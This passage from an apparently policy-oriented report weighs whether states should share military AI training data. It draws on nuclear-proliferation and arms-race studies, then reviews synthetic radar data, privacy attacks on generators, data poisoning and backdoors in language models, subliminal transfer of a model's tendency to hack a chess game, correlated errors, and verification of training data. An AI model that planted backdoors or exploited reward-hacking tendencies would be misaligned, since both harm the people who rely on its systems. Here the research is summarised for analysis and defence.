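Kroenig's estimate also rests on few events. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in his period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. His standard errors imply a plausible range of about 2 to 28 times the hazard. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, his estimate falls to about four times, with a range from almost no effect to 17 times. The finding held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time.

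In some cases, the history makes it plausible that nuclear assistance helped a country build weapons. In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant, supplied a weapon design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb.

Fuhrmann's estimate is harder to interpret. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its weapons programme began by one common dating. Fuhrmann puts its hazard of starting a programme 88 per cent higher in 1978 than in 1968, which adds 11 per cent for each of the eight additional agreements. In this type of model the increases compound, so the figure should be about 130 per cent. The same arithmetic gives absurd results for countries with many agreements. Belgium had signed 93 by 2000, enough to multiply its hazard more than 10,000 times, yet it never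 sought nuclear weapons. The number of agreements may matter for countries that start with few, but it is a poor guide to the risk in rich countries that constantly trade nuclear technology. A long-standing rival raised the hazard nearly tenfold, much more than any single agreement did.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, challenged Fuhrmann's article, and he replied in the same exchange. The wider dispute is whether ordinary civilian help is dangerous or only sensitive help is. Fuhrmann's dissertation includes measures of both in the same model and still finds an effect for ordinary agreements. Brown and Kaplow find no clear effect for either ordinary agreements or sensitive help once they account for the IAEA's fuel and reactor projects, but their data start only in 1972 and miss the early nuclear powers.

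In Miller's raw figures, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, compared with 0.20 per cent for the rest. The countries with reactors were also richer and more industrialised. After Miller allowed for that, the difference shrank and he could no longer distinguish it from chance. He concedes that weapons programmes are so rare that his tests could miss a real effect.

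He suggests two reasons why the effect might be small. A power programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and it makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. A country that wanted a bomb might do better to avoid nuclear power. In 1983 the CIA thought an Iraqi bomb depended on Iraq obtaining a large foreign reactor, but Iraq later acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed.

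Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation can hold back weapons work in developing countries because it strengthens the position of their scientists, who may then resist the government's plans or leave for jobs abroad.

These findings can be reconciled because assistance can make a weapon easier to build while also making the recipient easier to monitor and punish. The overall effect depends on how directly the assistance contributes to building a weapon and what conditions the supplier attaches.

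### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence

The best-known argument for sharing dangerous technology is the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today. Defenders of the treaty credit its bargain, which offers countries civilian nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager modelled this kind of bargain.

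Kennedy's fear does not show what would have happened without the treaty, and the statistical evidence on the treaty's effect is mixed. No state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member, according to Fuhrmann's dissertation. North Korea left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Fuhrmann estimated that members had about a 90 per cent lower hazard of starting a weapons programme when using one list of programme dates. The estimated reduction was about 55 per cent with another list, and Fuhrmann could not distinguish it from zero. Brown and Kaplow found no clear effect, but they warn that their model does not explain why states join. This matters because countries that do not want the bomb give up little by signing.

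It is also doubtful that states renounced nuclear weapons because they were offered civilian nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found that states which had legally renounced nuclear weapons were less likely to receive this technology, and that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive it. If suppliers had strictly followed the bargain of technology in return for renunciation, the pattern should have been the reverse. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, reports a continuing debate about whether the system built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

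Miller gives more credit to pressure from suppliers. In the 1970s the United States stopped sensitive exports to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or had the safeguards on those exports tightened. From 1978 it would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. The treaty years are therefore better evidence for supplying technology on strict conditions than for sharing it freely.

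### Why recipients are not a random sample

Suppose Poland joined a battlefield data platform and bought twice as many drones the following year. The data might have prompted the purchase, or Poland might have joined because it was already planning to buy them. Statisticians call this problem selection, meaning that the states that receive help differ from the others beforehand.

Selection bias is severe in the nuclear cases. Fuhrmann found in separate work that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier probably has a dangerous neighbour, which also gives it a reason to want a bomb.

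Kroenig tried to deal with this by matching observations of countries that had received sensitive help with observations of similar countries that had not, using measures such as wealth, alliances and rivalries. The estimated hazard for countries that had received help rose to more than 13 times that of the others. But he could match only on things that researchers had recorded. If two countries were alike on those measures but one leader secretly wanted the bomb much more, that leader would probably also have tried harder to get help.

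Fuhrmann instead estimated two equations together, one for which countries receive agreements and one for which countries pursue nuclear weapons. This method requires variables that affect whether a country receives agreements but do not directly affect whether it pursues weapons. One variable he used was whether the country was a rival of the United States or the Soviet Union. This is a weak choice because rivalry with a superpower is an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons.

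Brown and Kaplow found that countries with more fuel and reactor projects were more likely to start a weapons programme three years later, although the statistical evidence was weak. The same projects did not predict three years ahead whether an existing programme would continue. This suggests that help sometimes encouraged new programmes, while governments with existing programmes sought help.

### Defence cooperation agreements

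Denmark's agreement with Ukraine most closely resembles a defence cooperation agreement, in which two states plan joint work on matters such as research, training, procurement and exchanging secret information, but do not commit to defend each other. The political scientist Brandon Kinne collected these agreements for 1980 to 2010, and in 2018 he counted nearly a thousand in force. He found that two states are more likely to sign one if they already have agreements with the same other countries, so the agreements tend to form clusters.

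Kinne and Kang (2023) found that a single defence agreement tends to raise its members' military spending, because it commits them to new activities and lets each press the other to contribute. But when a state's partners also have agreements with one another, the state spends less. Kinne and Kang think this happens mainly because the group produces security more efficiently, and less because some members leave the work to others. By that reasoning, pooling data among NATO members might reduce their military spending, while a new agreement between two states with few shared partners might increase it.

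Neither the partners' spending nor the number of disputes between them shows how a rival responds. Lower spending may not reassure a rival, since the partners may be getting better weapons for less money. The number of disputes is also weak evidence of an agreement's effect on the partners themselves, because states rarely sign such agreements with countries they expect to fight. Peace between partners may reflect the friendship that led them to sign.

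Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state runs a greater risk of attack as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, since its opponents have a reason to act before the balance changes. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann studied military strikes on nuclear programmes. Many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards. After Israel attacked the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its efforts in greater secrecy. A rival is much less likely to bomb a data centre over a drone-training agreement, but it may similarly distrust the partners' stated purpose. If it responds with sabotage or hacking, the partners have a reason to hide more of what they do.

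### Whether arms races lead to war

If sharing did speed up an arms race, the danger would depend partly on whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics soon found that much of this contrast came from Wallace's methods. He split each world war into many pairs of opponents, so a few very large wars supplied most of his cases. He also scored each pair by multiplying the growth rates of the two sides' military spending, so a pair could count as an "arms race" mainly because one state was arming very fast.

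In 1983 Paul Diehl merged the overlapping disputes and counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides were building up quickly. With these changes, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and most of the wars had no such build-up before them.

In 1987 Michael Horn proposed another measure, which counted an arms race when both states' spending was growing faster than was normal for them and the growth was speeding up. He too found a link with war. Ten years later Susan Sample tested the competing measures on the same disputes and also found that mutual build-ups made escalation more likely. The link was much weaker after 1945, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more cautious.

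All these studies began with disputes, so they left out any arms race that deterred both sides from entering a dispute. In 2005 Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead began with a list of rival states and looked for arms races, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races raised the chance of both disputes and war.

That is the best design of the group, and it makes it hard to argue that arms races are generally harmless. It does not fully rule out selection effects, because two governments that expect to fight will arm beforehand, and that expectation could explain both the arms race and the war. None of these studies tests whether sharing technology starts an arms race, which is the first step in the argument.

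### From reactors to data

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be informative where the two technologies differ, because it may show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

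One such difference is that data is easier to copy. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. A state that receives a million labelled images can copy them perfectly in hours and pass them on. It still needs engineers to make good use of them, but far more countries have people who can train a vehicle detector than people who can run an enrichment plant. Trager expects software for autonomous weapons to spread easily for this reason, though he thinks rules with real penalties could slow its spread.

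The restraints that Miller describes would also be weaker, because a hard drive full of images is easy to hide and works without further supplies, whereas a reactor is visible from the air and needs fuel for decades. Strict conditions like those suppliers imposed on nuclear exports would be more practical if the data were shared on a closed platform, where the supplier can withhold fresh data, than if the files were copied.

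Demand for nuclear weapons and military AI also differs. Most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon, which is why much of the nuclear debate is about whether assistance tempts them to try. By contrast, many armed forces already want AI that recognises targets. Sharing data is more likely to help them get it sooner than to make them want it, so Kroenig's findings on capability are more relevant here than Fuhrmann's on temptation. If the parallel holds, sharing labelled images of military targets calls for more caution than general training in how to label images.

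Repeating these studies for shared military training data would be much harder. Kroenig could list every known recipient of sensitive nuclear assistance in a 12-row table and confirm each case from at least two sources. Nobody could compile a similar list of copied datasets, and no event as clear as a nuclear test shows when an army has acquired a good target detector. The arms race studies rely on military budgets or troop numbers, which may not change when better images make existing drones more accurate. Closed platforms could record who trained which model and when, but researchers and rivals would see the record only if the owner published it.

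## Experiments on synthetic data as a substitute for secret data

Researchers cannot yet compare large numbers of states that have shared military training data, but they can test the data itself. Synthetic data can serve as the "neutral ground" in Mantellassi's report only if a model trained on it recognises real targets and a partner who receives it learns little about the secret images it is based on. Experiments with radar images come fairly close to meeting the first condition. The second is harder to meet, mainly because most protective techniques hide individual records, while the greater risk to armed forces is often what the dataset reveals as a whole.

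### How well simulated images train a model

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and a computer combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and in most weather, and metal vehicles show up strongly. The standard test, MSTAR, uses real radar images of ten kinds of vehicle, including tanks, troop carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle for the model to identify, so random guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

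In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, which contains 1,345 pairs of real and simulated radar images, according to *IRASNet* (2024). Each pair shows the same type of vehicle from the same angle. Networks trained only on the simulated images have reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on the real ones. But Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that accuracy fell to 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable test.

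SAMPLE makes the task unusually easy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) explains that SAMPLE's simulations used 3D models of the actual vehicles in the real images. SAMPLE's creators also shifted the real images so that each vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the simulated image. A developer who uses simulation because they lack real images cannot take either of these steps.

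Camus and colleagues took on a harder task, using one ready-made 3D model with generic materials for each type of vehicle. They simulated 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Camus, Houssay and colleagues had earlier trained recognition models on images from two simulators in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025). The table compares results from both studies with the 99 per cent accuracy that Sizhe Chen and colleagues reached in 2016 by training on real images.

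| Training images | Accuracy on real MSTAR images |
|---|---|
| Simulated, ignoring echoes between vehicle and ground | 78% |
| Simulated, flat ground | 79% |
| Simulated, best single type of rough ground | 86% |
| Simulated, nine types of rough ground | 87% |
| Simulated, two simulators combined | Almost 88% |
| Real | About 99% |

The gap between simulated and real training data may be smaller than it looks. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that MSTAR's real training and test images have similar backgrounds, so a network trained on the real images can score well partly by learning the field where the vehicles stood. On the other hand, Camus and colleagues copied the resolution and noise level of the MSTAR radar, which a developer might not know for another country's sensor. They work with the company that makes both simulators, and the French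 defence ministry funded the 2026 study.

Mixing real and simulated data can help. Two teams used real images to train a network that makes simulated ones look more realistic, and reached almost 95 per cent. A third team tried a similar approach and got only 55 per cent. The method also fails on kinds of vehicle missing from the real images used to train the network, which are the kinds for which a developer most needs synthetic data.

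An accuracy of 87 per cent means the model misidentifies about one vehicle in eight. Partners could use such a model to compare methods or to start further training, but it would be a poor basis for choosing targets. Identifying vehicles from a drone over a crowded street is also harder than classifying MSTAR images, because the system must find each vehicle before identifying it.

### Why simulated images differ from real ones

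Every simulator simplifies physics. When microwaves hit a tank, some bounce off the ground before returning to the radar, and they bounce differently off tarmac and ploughed soil. When Camus and colleagues left out those echoes, their results fell by more than eight percentage points. Real vehicles also vary in ways that a single 3D model misses, since crews turn the turret, open hatches and add fuel tanks. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that the simulated ground in SAMPLE is too uniform, so its graininess and brightness differ from those of real ground.

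Developers can make the simulation more accurate or more varied. Camus and colleagues mostly chose variety, through domain randomisation. Each time the network trains on an image, their software randomly changes the resolution, background, noise and vehicle position, so the network cannot rely on any one quirk of the simulator. They also add small distortions designed to make the network misclassify images, which forces it to learn more robust features.

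Variety helped most when the researchers did not know what the real ground was like. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 86 per cent depending on which of the nine types of rough ground was used for training, and they could find the best type only by testing on real images. Training on all nine at once gave the best result possible without that knowledge. Combining two simulators helps for a similar reason, because their errors differ.

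Another worry is model collapse, which can happen when developers train each new generation of models on the output of the last. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that such models first lose rare cases and eventually produce nonsense. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when developers kept the original real data and added synthetic data to it. Partners who pass synthetic images back and forth should therefore label them and keep some real ones. Simulators such as those above carry less risk because they calculate images from physics instead of learning from earlier images.

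### How a generator can copy its source images

If the owner trains a generative model on secret images to make synthetic data, the model may memorise some of the images and reproduce them almost exactly. Most recent studies examine diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on 160 million pictures. They chose the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training set, typed in their captions, and generated 500 images for each. They recovered near-copies of 94 pictures. They also tried 1,000 pictures on Google's Imagen, a larger model, and recovered 23.

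Those rates are low, but copying is much more common when the training set is small. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on tiny pictures of animals and vehicles and generated 500 images with each model. With 100 training pictures, 483 of the 500 images were copies. The number fell to 401 with 200 pictures, 103 with 500 and two with 1,000. They found no copies with 2,000 or more.

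Treating 2,000 as a general threshold would be unsafe. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained a model more than a hundred times larger on similar pictures, and for longer. By the end of training, the share of generated pictures that were copies ranged from 1 per cent with 16,384 training pictures to 100 per cent with the smaller sets. The type of image can also matter a great deal. *RELICT-NI* reports that 90 per cent of the synthetic head scans from one generator were replicas of real patients' scans, compared with 10 per cent for a different kind of scan.

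A large military dataset can still have only a few hundred images of a new jammer or missile launcher. Successive frames of drone video are also almost identical, and repeated images are much easier to extract from a trained model.

Stopping training early can largely prevent copying. Favero and colleagues found that their models first learned to make good new pictures and only later began to copy the training pictures. Doubling the size of the training set roughly doubled the time before copying began. When they trained a model on 16,384 pictures and stopped before copying began, it produced no copies, and its pictures were at their best. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) reports that a different training method led to much less memorisation at the same image quality, even with 300 to 3,000 training pictures.

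### Guessing which records the owner used

Synthetic data can leak information even if it contains no copies of the original records. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the training set. Nasr and colleagues correctly identified 71 per cent of a diffusion model's training images while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of other images. However, they had full access to the model, and a partner who received only synthetic images would know less about it.

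Attacks that use only the released data have mixed results. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) tested such an attack on tables that nine types of generator made from 35 datasets. The attack generally outperformed earlier ones and worked especially well when a generator had nearly memorised its source data. The attacks in *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) did no better than random guessing against a synthetic dataset made from 9,000 records. That is encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed.

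Membership inference is probably a smaller danger than copying for most military images, because a rival would need to have the image already. It could still matter if the rival had intercepted drone video and wanted to know which flights the owner had used for training.

Owners' own checks may also falsely reassure them. One common check measures how far each synthetic record is from the closest real record and treats a large distance as safe. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that this check consistently missed leaks, including details that identified a single person. Other tests raise false alarms. Majhi and Bagchi found that a standard test for copying flagged ten of 24 generators that had copied essentially nothing. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that anyone who calls synthetic data private should say which attacks it resists and provide evidence. They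 add that rare records are often more exposed than common ones. This is a problem for an army if its rarest images are also its most secret.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The best-known mathematical protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what the owner releases. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and M is the process that turns a dataset into a release. For any set of possible releases S,

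Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. If a revealing result had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing when a certain image was left out of the data, including the image could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, or almost 30 per cent at ε = 8. These are worst cases, and actual leakage may be much lower. Many systems use a slightly weaker version of the guarantee that allows a small additional probability, δ.

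Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much each image can change the model during training and then adding random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which tends to make the synthetic data less useful.

The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same secret. If ten frames show the same hidden radar site, the limit for all ten at ε = 1 is e^10, or about 22,000. An owner could treat a whole flight as one record, but that would require more noise. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2022) explains that extending differential privacy to groups generally leaves useful data only if the groups are small compared with the dataset. This extension is therefore unsuitable for hiding facts about the dataset as a whole.

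### Secrets about the whole dataset

Armed forces mostly want to hide facts of that kind, such as which sensors they have, where they have been flying and which targets they cannot recognise. In January 2018, analysts noticed that a map of combined exercise routes published by the fitness company Strava showed the outlines of US bases abroad, although it named no individual runner. Chen and Ohrimenko give the civilian example of Lebanon, which has not held a national census since 1932 because the overall balance between its religious groups is so sensitive.

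Property inference attacks try to discover such facts from a model or its output. In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the first such attacks on image generators. They used a second model to label generated faces as male or female, then took the share of men as an estimate of the share in the training set. Their estimates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and by an average of 9.7 points in a similar test that estimated the share of young people.

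Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, did the same with 20 diffusion models, and their estimates were off by 0 to 7 points. They used only generated images and did not need to know what kind of model had produced them. About 500 images were enough for a stable estimate, far fewer than a partner would need to train a target detector.

A rival with synthetic drone images could use the same approach to estimate what share of the originals came from infrared cameras, how sharp those cameras were, or how often the drones flew over snow. If the images included many T-72 tanks but hardly any mobile air defence systems, the rival might guess that the owner's detector was weak on air defences. It could not be certain, because generators can also drop rare categories. *PEARL* (2026) warns that a synthetic dataset can pass a privacy check and still lose the categories that models were meant to learn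 from it. The published attacks used faces and personal records, so the rival's estimates might be less accurate for military images.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk because it reveals facts about a dataset rather than a particular person. That is reasonable for a hospital protecting its patients, but the facts an army most wants to hide may be about the dataset as a whole, and these could leak even if every individual image were protected.

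Language models have a similar weakness. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) found that attackers could infer facts about the data used to adapt a model to a specialised field. An army that shared a model trained on its intelligence reports might reveal which regions or weapons the reports covered most.

Several defences try to hide the true proportions. Hu and Pang steer their generator towards a chosen mix, such as half men and half women, whatever the real mix was. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) retrain a language model so that its output suggests a different mix. Chen and Ohrimenko use distribution privacy, a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy, except that it makes two possible descriptions of the whole dataset hard to tell apart.

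All three defences require the owner to decide in advance which facts to hide. An army can list the obvious ones, such as the share of infrared images, but may overlook a pattern that a foreign analyst would find useful. A gap in the data is even harder to hide, because an owner with no pictures of a certain launcher can disguise this only by inventing some, and poor fakes would mislead its partners too.

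### Usefulness against secrecy

Better synthetic data often leaks more about the data used to train the generator. As their diffusion models improved during training, Nasr and colleagues went from identifying 7 per cent of the training pictures to nearly 100 per cent, again with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Hu and Pang's estimates also became more accurate as the generated images improved.

The trade-off is stricter for some kinds of secret than for others. With early stopping, a generator can make good images without copying, at least when it has enough training data. In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of celebrity photographs. Until the models began to memorise, they produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, which suggests that they had learned what celebrity photographs generally look like rather than the details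 of particular ones. But an army may need to keep secret what its images generally look like. A partner needs those general patterns to train a useful detector, so the army cannot remove them all without making the data much less valuable.

Simulation avoids part of this problem. Camus and colleagues made their images from public 3D models, so there were no secret photographs to copy. But the images imitated a particular radar, and a military dataset made the same way could reveal how sharp and how noisy its owner's radar was. Because the simulators add the radar's effects after producing an idealised image, partners could share the idealised images and each add the effects of their own radar in private. They could then test the trained models on their own secret images and share only the scores, though even a score could reveal a weakness.

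Synthetic data is probably the most realistic neutral ground for states that do not trust one another. Models trained on it would be good enough for joint research but considerably worse than those trained on real data. To close the remaining gap, the states would probably need exact vehicle models, real sensor settings or battlefield images, which are what they wanted to keep secret.

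## Experiments on hidden defects, common errors and proof of training

The owner of shared data worries about leakage, while the recipient has to worry about whether the data is sound. A recipient of labelled images can look through them and correct obvious mistakes, such as a troop carrier labelled "ambulance". But some defects are invisible, and others do harm only after the recipient adds its own data.

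### Defects that inspection can miss

Attackers poison a dataset by planting examples that change what a model learns from it. They often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. A vehicle detector with a backdoor might pass every test and then ignore any tank with a certain marking.

A large dataset may not dilute the effect of a few bad examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The largest model learned from about 40 times as much text as the smallest, but an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents for each. If images behave the same way, a large pool of data from ten allies is hardly safer than a small one, and an intruder could get in through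 any of the ten.

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 examples meant to plant a harmless backdoor that would make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. The model never did so. After they added 100,000 clean examples, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time for Michael and never for other names. They think the contrast with clean examples lets the model connect the behaviour with the trigger. A small network that reads handwritten digits showed the same pattern, misreading 9.8 per cent of marked test digits at first and 60.5 per cent after they added 9,000 clean images.

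A coalition cannot rule out backdoors in a pooled dataset by checking each member's contribution separately, because the combined data could contain one even if every part passed. The members would have to test a model trained on the final mixture, and test again whenever anyone added data.

The effect has limits. When Clarke and colleagues tested for harmful answers instead of German ones, the rate of harmful answers under the trigger rose only from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent. In the German experiment, the poisoning needed a minimum number of bad examples and worked best when the clean data closely resembled them. In the digit experiment, which is the closest to target recognition, the poisoned images had wrong labels that a careful checker would have noticed.

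A dataset can also pass on a trait that nobody meant to include. Developers often use one AI model to produce training data for another, and the second model can pick up traits of the first from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, gave a model a tendency to cheat at computer chess, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy tried to hack the game in 58.3 per cent of its matches, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original. In another test, the first model answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. After training on number lists, the second model did the same on 23.5 per cent of such prompts, but never for male names. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, warn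 that a standard audit of the data would not catch the hidden signal.

Researchers disagree about how far this effect reaches beyond the laboratory. The two models usually have to start from the same base model, and Dubiński and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depends on the training set-up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning (further training an existing model) that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole network. Even if that is right, an army that adapts a public model on a small budget would still have reason to worry, because it may well use LoRA.

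There are also partial defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports hidden transfer in all eight new tasks it covers, along with a method that identified and prevented it without harming the model's performance. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a modified training method reduced the transfer and kept most of the useful learning, but that rewording the data often failed.

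Nearly all of this research concerns language models, so the risk for vehicle detectors is uncertain. It probably depends on how a partner made the data. Camus and colleagues used physics-based radar simulators, which involve no earlier model whose traits could pass to one trained on the data. The risk would be higher with images from a generative model or AI-written labels, especially if the allies all built on the same public model.

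Allies have little reason to poison one another's data, but a hostile intelligence service that broke into one ally's files could compromise every system trained on them. Each partner therefore has to trust the others' security as well as their motives. On a closed platform, a partner cannot inspect the images and has to rely on testing the finished model.

Suspicion alone may spoil an exchange between rivals, because the recipient cannot rule out a backdoor and an honest supplier cannot prove there is none. This weakens Stafford and Trager's bargain, which trades technology for restraint, since the laggard must believe the technology is sound. Suspicion may also make sharing less dangerous. A cautious army would use a rival's images only to test systems it had trained on its own data.

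### When several systems make the same mistake

Even clean data can cause problems if many systems learn from it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their collective decisions can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone.

The experiment closest to data sharing is in *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), which trained groups of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a borrower was a good risk and whether the loan was large. The models in a group either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same size from the same source. Average error rates were almost identical, but training on shared records generally produced more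 people whom every model got wrong. The pattern did not hold in every test, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. Two large collections from the same front might therefore offer little more variety than one.

Sharing a model had less predictable effects than sharing data. Bommasani and colleagues adapted a widely used image model to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The adapted versions had fewer failures in common than networks trained only on the celebrity photographs, perhaps because broad earlier training kept them from learning the quirks of one collection. On this evidence, sharing a narrow dataset may be a bigger problem than sharing a broadly trained model.

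Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

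Polling more models is a weak remedy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two systems fail together. If they miss a share p1 and p2 of cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

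P(both miss) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is what chance alone would produce. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two warning systems each miss 5 per cent of launches. If their errors are independent, 0.25 per cent of launches get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 3.1 per cent do, and the second system catches only 38 per cent of the launches that the first one misses, instead of 95 per cent.

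| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 6.4% |

The table also shows why it is hard to judge whether allies should pool data. Suppose two allies with separate data each miss 10 per cent of launches, and pooling halves each miss rate but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.6. If their errors were independent before pooling, both now miss the same launch about three times as often, even though each system has improved. If the correlation was already 0.3, both miss the same launch slightly less often after pooling. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that errors are unlikely to be fully independent before pooling, which favours pooling.

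Buying from different suppliers may help less than planners hope. When Gorbett and colleagues paired language models from different families, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and in another set of tests that share rose slightly. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) adds that standard training often does not produce models that err differently unless developers aim for it.

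In a crisis, shared false alarms could be as dangerous as shared misses. Officials with a few minutes to decide may treat a second system's alarm as confirmation of the first. If both systems learned from the same recordings, both could mistake an unfamiliar event, such as the Norwegian scientific rocket launch of 1995, for an attack. By the same formula, if each system wrongly raised the alarm for 5 per cent of unusual launches, a correlation of 0.6 would make a double false alarm about 12 times as likely as it would be with independent systems. The danger could be greater if rivals trained their systems on the same public dataset, because both sides might misread one event at the same moment and then react to each other's alert. These are inferences from exams, loans and forecasts. Real warning systems also rely on different kinds of sensor, which should make their errors less alike.

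One counterargument is that similar systems are easier to predict. If two navies trained their patrol boats on the same images, each could use its own boats to test which manoeuvres the other's would classify as threatening, and avoid them. Allies would also benefit, because a fault that one found would probably be worth fixing in all their systems.

This argument works best for routine encounters, in which both sides want to avoid an accident. In wartime, the same knowledge would help an enemy build a decoy that fooled every member of an alliance. The predictions might also be poor, since the models that Bommasani and colleagues trained on shared data did not always fail on the same people. For warning systems, independence looks more valuable than predictability, because a second system is meant to catch the first one's mistakes.

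### How a developer could prove what a model learned from

A state might want to show a rival that the model on its patrol boat was trained on pictures of fishing boats as well as warships, without handing over the pictures. The rival would have little reason to take its word, and testing the finished model would not prove the claim. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that statistical tests cannot reliably show whether a developer used a particular record, so the developer has to commit to its training data before training.

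Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a protocol for this, partly because countries may not trust one another's claims about military AI. It lets the verifier see the data, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how to keep the data hidden. The two would work together roughly as follows.

1. The developer runs each training example through a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint completely.
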